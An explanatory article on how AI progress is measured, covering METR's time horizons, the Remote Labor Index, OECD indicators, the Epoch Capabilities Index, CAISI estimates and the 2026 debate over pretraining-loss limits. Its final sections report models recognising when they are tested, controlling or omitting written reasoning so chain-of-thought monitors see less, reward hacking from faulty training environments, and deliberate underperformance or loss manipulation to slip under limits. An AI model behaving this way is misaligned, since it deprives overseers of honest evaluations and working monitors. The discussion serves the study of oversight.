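The version that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from questions that take a person a few seconds to projects of more than 20 hours. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and times them on the tasks. If several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times as its length. If nobody has completed it, a researcher estimates the length.

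METR then runs each AI model several times on every task and records whether each attempt succeeded. Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where it crosses 80%, is shorter.

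The curve has two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon and a slope that says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × doublings))

Here "doublings" is the number of times a task's length must double to reach the 50% horizon. It is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. METR's formula uses natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling equals about 0.87 in METR's units.

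Take a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so:

80% horizon = 8 / 2^2.31 ≈ 1.6 hours

The same curve gives the chance of success at other lengths:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
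| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The best models' measured progress can differ greatly between the 50% and 80% horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, the 50% horizon roughly doubled, from 5.9 hours to 12.0 hours, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70 minutes.

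Part of the reason is that Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks. The logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing such tasks, so fitting these failures makes the curve flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

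#### Five to 66 hours

Lee reports a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. METR calculates these intervals by drawing many random samples from its tasks and the models' attempts, then fitting the curve to each sample. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

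Time-horizon estimates saturate differently from MMLU scores, which bunch together near 93%. The time horizon has no maximum, so the estimates keep rising as they become less certain. Someone looking only at the dots on the chart could mistake the growing uncertainty for faster progress. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says the chart made this mistake more likely by cutting off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6.

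Later models were even harder to measure. METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

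New long tasks are expensive to prepare. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few professionals can leave their jobs for a month to take part. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest.

#### Which findings hold up

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. METR found that 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The longest times in noisy data tend to be too high, and METR's rough correction for this would reduce the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out. This makes tasks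 look longer and raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR says that the task set is the main source of uncertainty in its results. When it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty.

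The time people need to complete a task is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that human completion time predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a marked kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's score would be less meaningful if its horizon fell in that range.

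Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes much further and argues that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the sample of people is small and biased and that the tasks are artificial. They are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. METR accepts most of the points about the tasks. It compares its human times to those of a new employee or contractor, since an experienced person who already knew the project would be faster. It has also found that agents do worse on messier work.

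Witkin is right that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of anyone's job, but this is an argument against careless readings more than against the measure. On the same tasks, with the same flaws, the horizon still rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

The restriction to software is harder to overcome. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, an eight-hour horizon in software would correspond to 5 to 12 minutes of screen-based computer use. A headline figure would therefore need the label "software tasks" every time.

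#### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced the saturated task set with one that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The exponential trend continues, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

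According to both articles, the original chart showed a doubling about every four months. Kwa and colleagues had reported seven months, and the four-month figure is closer to METR's later estimate for models since 2023. Publishers who quote a doubling time have to state the period it covers.

The update also reports tests of judgement, which is hard to grade automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where software can check the answer, so a time horizon based on such tasks may grow faster than overall ability.

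### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) reports the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent can complete to a professional standard. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid for, from 23 fields of digital work. The agent has to produce the finished work, and people judge whether it is at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, and Mazeika and colleagues described AI performance as "near the floor". Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3%, or 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points either way, so Fable's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

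Such a scale is least informative at its ends. When the best agent completed six projects, an agent that completed four could not reliably be called worse, and agents could improve without scoring higher. The score has risen fast since then, perhaps partly because work that had been almost good enough began to pass. The index is now in the middle of its range, where it separates models well, but at the current pace it could be close to saturation within a year or two.

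The percentage is a share of freelance projects, not of jobs. Freelance projects are self-contained and come with written instructions, unlike most of what employees do. Each project counts once, whatever its price, so 41.3% is not the share of the money that clients paid. A client also does not know in advance which projects will succeed, so someone has to check all of them, and checking a large project may take much of the time saved.

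### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

The OECD's indicators use experts' judgement in place of a test score. In its account of the method, the OECD argues that benchmark results alone are unclear to non-specialists, and that even AI researchers cannot easily tell what they imply about real situations. It published a trial version of the indicators in June 2025, after five years of work by more than 50 experts, according to the abstract in ICTlogy's *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*.

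The indicators cover nine areas of human ability:

- language
- social interaction
- problem-solving
- creativity
- metacognition and critical thinking, where metacognition means awareness of one's own thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

Each scale has five levels, from very limited or basic functions at level 1 to full human capacity at level 5, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The first edition placed the AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area.

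A minister can understand such a rating without knowing what a benchmark is. The scale also covers abilities that have no good test, including physical ones that language-model benchmarks do not measure, and AI cannot reach the top of the scale until it matches people. The technical report describes a tenth indicator, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the trial version.

The ratings are too coarse to track yearly progress, because there are only five levels and a model could improve greatly without reaching the next one. AI has also advanced so much since late 2024 that the first ratings no longer describe current systems. Experts may disagree about whether a system has reached a level, and readers cannot recalculate the experts' judgements from published data, whereas they can recalculate METR's results.

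The levels are most useful for comparing AI with the demands of particular jobs. The OECD has since matched the indicators to occupations and created an AI Capability Gap Index, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. A job that depends on language can have a very different gap from one that depends on handling objects, even though the same AI systems are available to both.

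## How many tests are combined into one capability index

Epoch AI estimates that a single benchmark can track AI progress for only one to three years before it saturates. A capability index combines many benchmarks, easy and hard, to cover a much longer period on one scale. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The index ranks Google's models, and Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors. Epoch AI describes the index as independent and publishes the code.

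The index combines scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. It estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. Averaging the raw scores would not work, because different models have taken different tests. For example, a 2023 model that got 70% on easy questions is not better than a 2026 model that got 50% on research mathematics.

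### Capability, difficulty and slope

Each AI model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which says how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them with a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. METR's time horizon is also based on a logistic curve, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, whereas the ECI infers difficulty from the scores alone.

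Take an illustrative slope of 0.2 and two models with capabilities of 140 and 150:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Expected score at 140 | Expected score at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 27% | 73% |
| 110 | 99.75% | 99.97% |

The two models' scores differ clearly on the harder benchmark but barely on the easier one. If the easier benchmark had 1,000 questions, the weaker model would miss two or three and the stronger one would usually miss none, so a few errors in the answer key could hide the gap.

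Slopes vary a lot between real tests. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35 more. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off that test designers face here. A test with a thousand questions of similar difficulty measures a narrow range of ability precisely. Mixing the difficulties widens the range but makes the results noisier at each level.

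### Fitting all the scores together

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The program did not use release dates or training compute, so the rise in capability over time is a result of the fit, not an assumption.

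Models that have taken more than one test link the old tests to the new ones. Suppose that two tests, A and B, both have a slope of 0.2, and that three models took them:

| Model | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | Not tested | 73% |

The old model's capability equals the difficulty of A. The middle model's scores put it 10 points above A and 5 points below B, so B is 15 points harder than A. The new model is 5 points above B and therefore 20 points above the old model, although the two have no test in common. In practice the program must also estimate the slopes and reconcile scores that disagree, so it needs many models that link tests in this way. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer benchmark results. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little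 information.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to fix two values themselves, much as the Celsius scale was set using the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

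#### Margins of error

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates uncertainty. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say that the new method gives better-justified margins and allows direct comparisons between models. The program now draws thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of finding one best set. A model's published score is its average across these sets, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. An analyst can also count how often one model scores above another, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap.

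The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, which used the older method, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3, with an interval of 148.9 to 152.5. LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 96.0, with an interval of 85.6 to 103.4. Comparisons between leading models are therefore much more reliable than comparisons with models from the early years of the series.

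Adding new models and tests changes the fit, so old scores can move even if nobody has retested the models. Meta's Llama 3-70B scored 119.1 in the data behind Epoch AI's 2024 acceleration estimate and 122.6 in the September 2026 data. Part of that difference may come from the older models that Epoch AI added for the acceleration study. One model's score in an old article and another's on the current website may therefore come from different fits.

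### What the scale permits

Epoch AI acknowledges that an ECI score means nothing on its own, but differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a later model 20 points above GPT-5 would be an equally large advance on this scale. If the best score rose by 8 points a year in one period and 16 in another, progress on the index was twice as fast in the second period.

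Ratios of scores have no meaning, so the index cannot show that one model is "twice as capable" as another. Its scale, like that of the Arena leaderboard, has no true zero. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the original GPT-4 scored 1.60, which might suggest that GPT-5 was 66% more capable. On the ECI, the scores are 150 and about 126, which would make GPT-5 19% more capable. The same method produced both pairs of scores, but the two scales have different zeros and units, which are arbitrary.

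A rise from 100 to 110 on the index should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This follows from the formula's assumption that scores trace a logistic curve, and no independent measurement confirms that the steps are equal. Equal steps on the index also do not imply equal steps in usefulness or risk.

ECI scores can be related to more concrete measures. GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, had an ECI of 142 and scored 78% on a practice version of a US mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Ho and colleagues also compared their scores with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures, and its predictions for the rest closely matched their actual horizons (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.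 The best models have recently gained 14 points a year, which would double the horizon about every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate.

### The top scores in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 24 points above GPT-5's score, a larger gap than between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 where GPT-5 scored 50%, the formula predicts 99% for Fable 5.2.

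The record was also above the earlier trend. Extending the line that Epoch AI fitted in September gives about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. The comparison is rough, because the change of method that month may have affected the new score but not the line.

Before that, the leading models had similar scores. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the September data, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was almost 6 points wide. A 2-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, even before considering what the tests leave out.

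A high score on the index does not show that a model can do a job. In November Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which then had the two highest scores on the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met the standard it expects of an employee.

### The acceleration in 2024

The most important finding from the index so far is the acceleration of April 2024, which Epoch AI estimates at 90%. Its researchers listed the 17 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 that each had the highest ECI to date when it came out. They then fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet, and chose the date that gave the smallest errors.

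The best date for the break was 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, an acceleration of 85%, slightly less than the headline figure. Ho and colleagues had earlier found a break in the same month, with a ratio of 1.95.

Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using measures that penalise the extra flexibility. In 2,000 resampled versions of the data, the two-line fit scored better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other. The size and date of the speed-up are much less certain. The 90% interval for its size is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024.

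Ho and colleagues also tested their method of finding breaks on simulated data with no acceleration, and it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommended treating a detected break as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Epoch AI adds that a single break is a simplification, since real accelerations may be gradual.

Later work strengthens the evidence for the speed-up but describes it differently. In a comparison of curves published in April 2026, Epoch AI found that two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. By September 2026, the estimates for the ECI were 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

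This may also explain why the supposed break is dated to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. That release also came after the end of the date's 90% interval. The original method forced the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump and had to start the steeper line earlier. Extended backwards, the separate lines from September 2026 cross around February 2024, when no reasoning model was available. The April date is probably a product of the method, and "since reasoning models arrived" describes the change better.

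The evidence is less clear on how general the acceleration was. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its problems and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. There is also little WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning, so they are stronger evidence of acceleration in those subjects than in AI as a whole.

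### Other indexes

#### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for its own use and described the result in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A companion page on Epoch AI says Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

Internal tests let Anthropic score models that it has not released, and outside developers cannot train on the questions. But few models from other companies have been run on those tests, so there are few links between Anthropic's data and the public data. Anthropic's scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, although both are called ECI. Outsiders also cannot recalculate Anthropic's scores. Globaia points out that METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic used Anthropic's version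 of the index.

#### Artificial Analysis

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average of benchmark scores. A weighted average is easier to explain than a logistic fit, and the publisher chooses the weights openly instead of estimating them statistically. But every model must have a score on every test, and the publisher has to replace tests as they saturate, which breaks the time series.

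The two methods can rank the same models differently. Suppose model P scores 70% on WeirdML and 50% on ARC-AGI, while model Q scores 50% and 62%. With equal weights, P averages 60% and Q averages 56%, so P ranks higher. A least-squares fit with the slopes and difficulty given above puts P at about 146.7 and Q at about 147.4, which reverses the order. P's WeirdML score alone corresponds to a capability of 156, but a model with that capability would be expected to score about 90% on ARC-AGI, so the fit gives little weight to P's lead on WeirdML.

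In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, and the model was also in the top two on the ECI. But the two indexes use unrelated scales. Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Mini, a small model from Thinking Machines, a score of 20, far below any score in Epoch AI's list.

#### The US government's estimate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, has published aggregate estimates, but only in reports on particular Chinese models. For its spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported using 16 benchmarks, 35 models and a method inspired by item response theory. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. It later published a similar comparison for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

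CAISI's scale is easier to interpret than the ECI because every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. A copy of its results in the forum discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* lists a top score of 1,260 and two lowest scores of 800 and 749. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* estimates from the chart that GPT-5.5 scored about 1,250 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 800. The 460-point gap between 1,260 and 800 multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

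The ECI gives almost the same delay. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 when it came out in April 2026, and GPT-5 had passed that level eight and a half months earlier. Given the uncertainty in DeepSeek's score, the gap could be about 5 to 10 months.

But CAISI and the ECI differ on which Chinese model was best. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable so far, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which were both already available, scored 151.0 and 150.9 on the ECI. The differences are within the margins of error, and CAISI may not have tested Kimi K2.6, which came out only four days before DeepSeek's model.

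The choice of tests could also matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's testing than in its developer's own report. A forum commenter noticed that two of the largest gaps were on private CAISI benchmarks. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests, which would make the private results more trustworthy. The private tests may instead favour American models in ways that nobody outside the government can check. Publishing a sample of the questions would help outsiders judge between these explanations.

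| Index | Method | Tests | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ECI | Logistic fit | 41 benchmarks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 |
| Anthropic's version | Logistic fit, adapted from Epoch AI's | Hundreds, mostly internal | Not comparable with Epoch AI's |
| Artificial Analysis | Weighted average | Benchmarks and weights chosen by the publisher | Average score |
| CAISI | Fit inspired by item response theory | 16 benchmarks, some private | 200 points triple the odds of success |

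### Objections to the statistical method

#### One number for many abilities

The formula describes each model with a single number, even though models have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but 3 points lower (164 to 167) on the version of the ECI that covers only software engineering. Astra's score of 170 on the mathematics version was a record. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A separate analysis that they cite found two main dimensions in the scores, general capability and what it called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

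In reply, Epoch AI points out that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.73, and it was 0.68 even for tests from different subjects. This justifies using one number to follow progress over several years. That number is less helpful for ranking the current leaders, because much of the correlation comes from newer models being better than older ones at nearly everything. Subject scores are a better guide for comparing closely matched models, where enough tests exist to calculate them.

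#### Missing scores

Ho and colleagues had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or 19%. The method can work with gaps this large, provided that the benchmarks have enough models in common. The gaps are not random, because testers concentrate on leading models and rarely run new tests on old ones. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has yet done well on them.

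The new method cannot handle scores of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. It might do so because, in the formula with a slope of 0.2, a score of 99.9% by itself puts a model 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it 23 points above. The model's other scores limit the effect, but the problem could grow as leading models get perfect scores on more tests.

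#### Tests chosen by developers

Some scores come from developers' own reports, and developers can leave out tests on which their models did badly. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome. Test conditions still vary, and when Ho and colleagues had several results for the same model under different settings, they used the highest.

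Independent testing does not correct for a developer training its model to do well on a particular benchmark. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI may understate how far behind those models are. In July 2026 Kimi K3 reached 157.3, a level that an American model had passed only about four months earlier. That looks like a much shorter delay than CAISI found in the spring, but some of the improvement may reflect training for the tests.

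The choice of benchmarks also affects the fit, which uses each benchmark's overall score and not the individual questions. Splitting one test into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight, even if every model's answers stayed the same. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the individual questions instead, as schools do. They lacked question-by-question results for many of the benchmarks, so testers and developers would have to publish those as well as total scores.

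## Pretraining loss as a shared measure

A capability index needs a steady supply of new benchmarks, because the old ones become too easy for newer models. AI companies have long used a simpler measure, pretraining loss, for their own planning. It shows how badly a pretrained model predicts text it did not see in training, and testers can calculate it without exam questions or graders. Companies rarely published it until November 2026, when OpenAI released its figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed common limits based on them. Anthropic released its own figures less than two weeks later and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits.

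### What loss and perplexity measure

Before each token in the test text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The tester notes the probability of the token that actually comes next, takes its natural logarithm and averages the results over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of choices. A loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between about two equally likely tokens at each step. Loss is also called "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy".

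Loss also measures compression. A program can store text in less space by giving short codes to the tokens that a model predicts with high probability, so better predictions make smaller files. Dividing the loss by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it into bits, so at a loss of 0.76 the text would take up about 1.1 bits per token.

### Why loss falls smoothly

Most benchmarks score an answer as right or wrong, but loss depends on how much probability the model gives the correct token. If a model raises that probability from 10% to 20%, the loss on that token falls by 0.69, even if another token still has a higher probability. Many such small improvements, averaged over a large text, produce a steady decline in loss.

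Researchers usually describe the effect of training compute with a curve of this form, where a and b are constants that they estimate from smaller training runs:

loss = floor + a / compute^b

If the floor is 0.50, b is 0.1 and a model has a loss of 0.90, ten times as much compute would lower the loss to 0.82, and a hundred times as much would lower it to 0.75. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of what remains above the floor. Better algorithms and data also lower the loss without extra compute, so loss reflects efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses. This matters now that some leading Claude models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

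Loss has a floor because some text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's choice of variable name. But the tokens in ordinary text range in difficulty from a closing bracket, which almost any model can predict, to the next step of a hard proof. Models can keep improving after they have mastered the easy tokens, so loss has not levelled off as MMLU scores did.

There is also evidence that loss tracks ability. Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes with equal losses performed equally well on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. However, these models had the same training data, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), while models from different companies share none of these.

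### OpenAI's figures and proposal

In an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki called for companies to compare their models by pretraining loss and to base shared safety standards on it. He chose loss because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its own progress. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of company code that it does not use for training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

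GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Below 0.8, models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics. When OpenAI's staff gave open mathematics problems to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began resolving them one after another. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The loss can therefore be used to warn that new abilities are likely, but not to predict which ones.

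The decline has recently become much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected lines to OpenAI's series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The annual decline in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the series as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

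OpenAI's latest internal model has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, along with models that more often recognise when someone is testing them. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

Pachocki wants companies to commit to stopping at a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to continue. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone. PYMNTS noted that he set neither a first limit nor a date. The limits would use perplexity and "other measurements", which he did not specify.

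The essay lists four weaknesses of loss as a shared measure:

- Companies use different test texts and training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out advances made after pretraining, including reasoning.
- Nobody knows the floor. As models approach it, loss will fall more slowly, but each small reduction may bring a larger gain in ability.

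### Kaplan's three drawbacks

In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using it as the basis for a limit. His strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, which 机器之心 lists with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
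|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning raised the score by 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

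The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company could raise its measured loss to stay within a limit. It could change how quickly the training adjustments shrink towards the end of a run, train partly for a different objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. These changes would not necessarily weaken the model that customers eventually use, and customers do not pay for low loss, so the company would lose almost nothing. To lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or underperform deliberately, which auditors could detect more easily.

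Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a company building a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Any Z in the test text would have zero probability, making the perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but to find subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had concealed. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company can have good technical reasons to change its tokenizer or training objective.

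The third drawback is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies could apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. Kaplan links some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

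Anthropic also compared four models post-trained at about the same time. In automated tests of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. The larger Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so part of its good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

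Better pretraining carries its own safety risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to check. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He argues that developers can also strengthen the monitoring models, and he still considers it riskier to limit only pretraining.

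His alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds several other measures:

- a capability index, which testers calculate after post-training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
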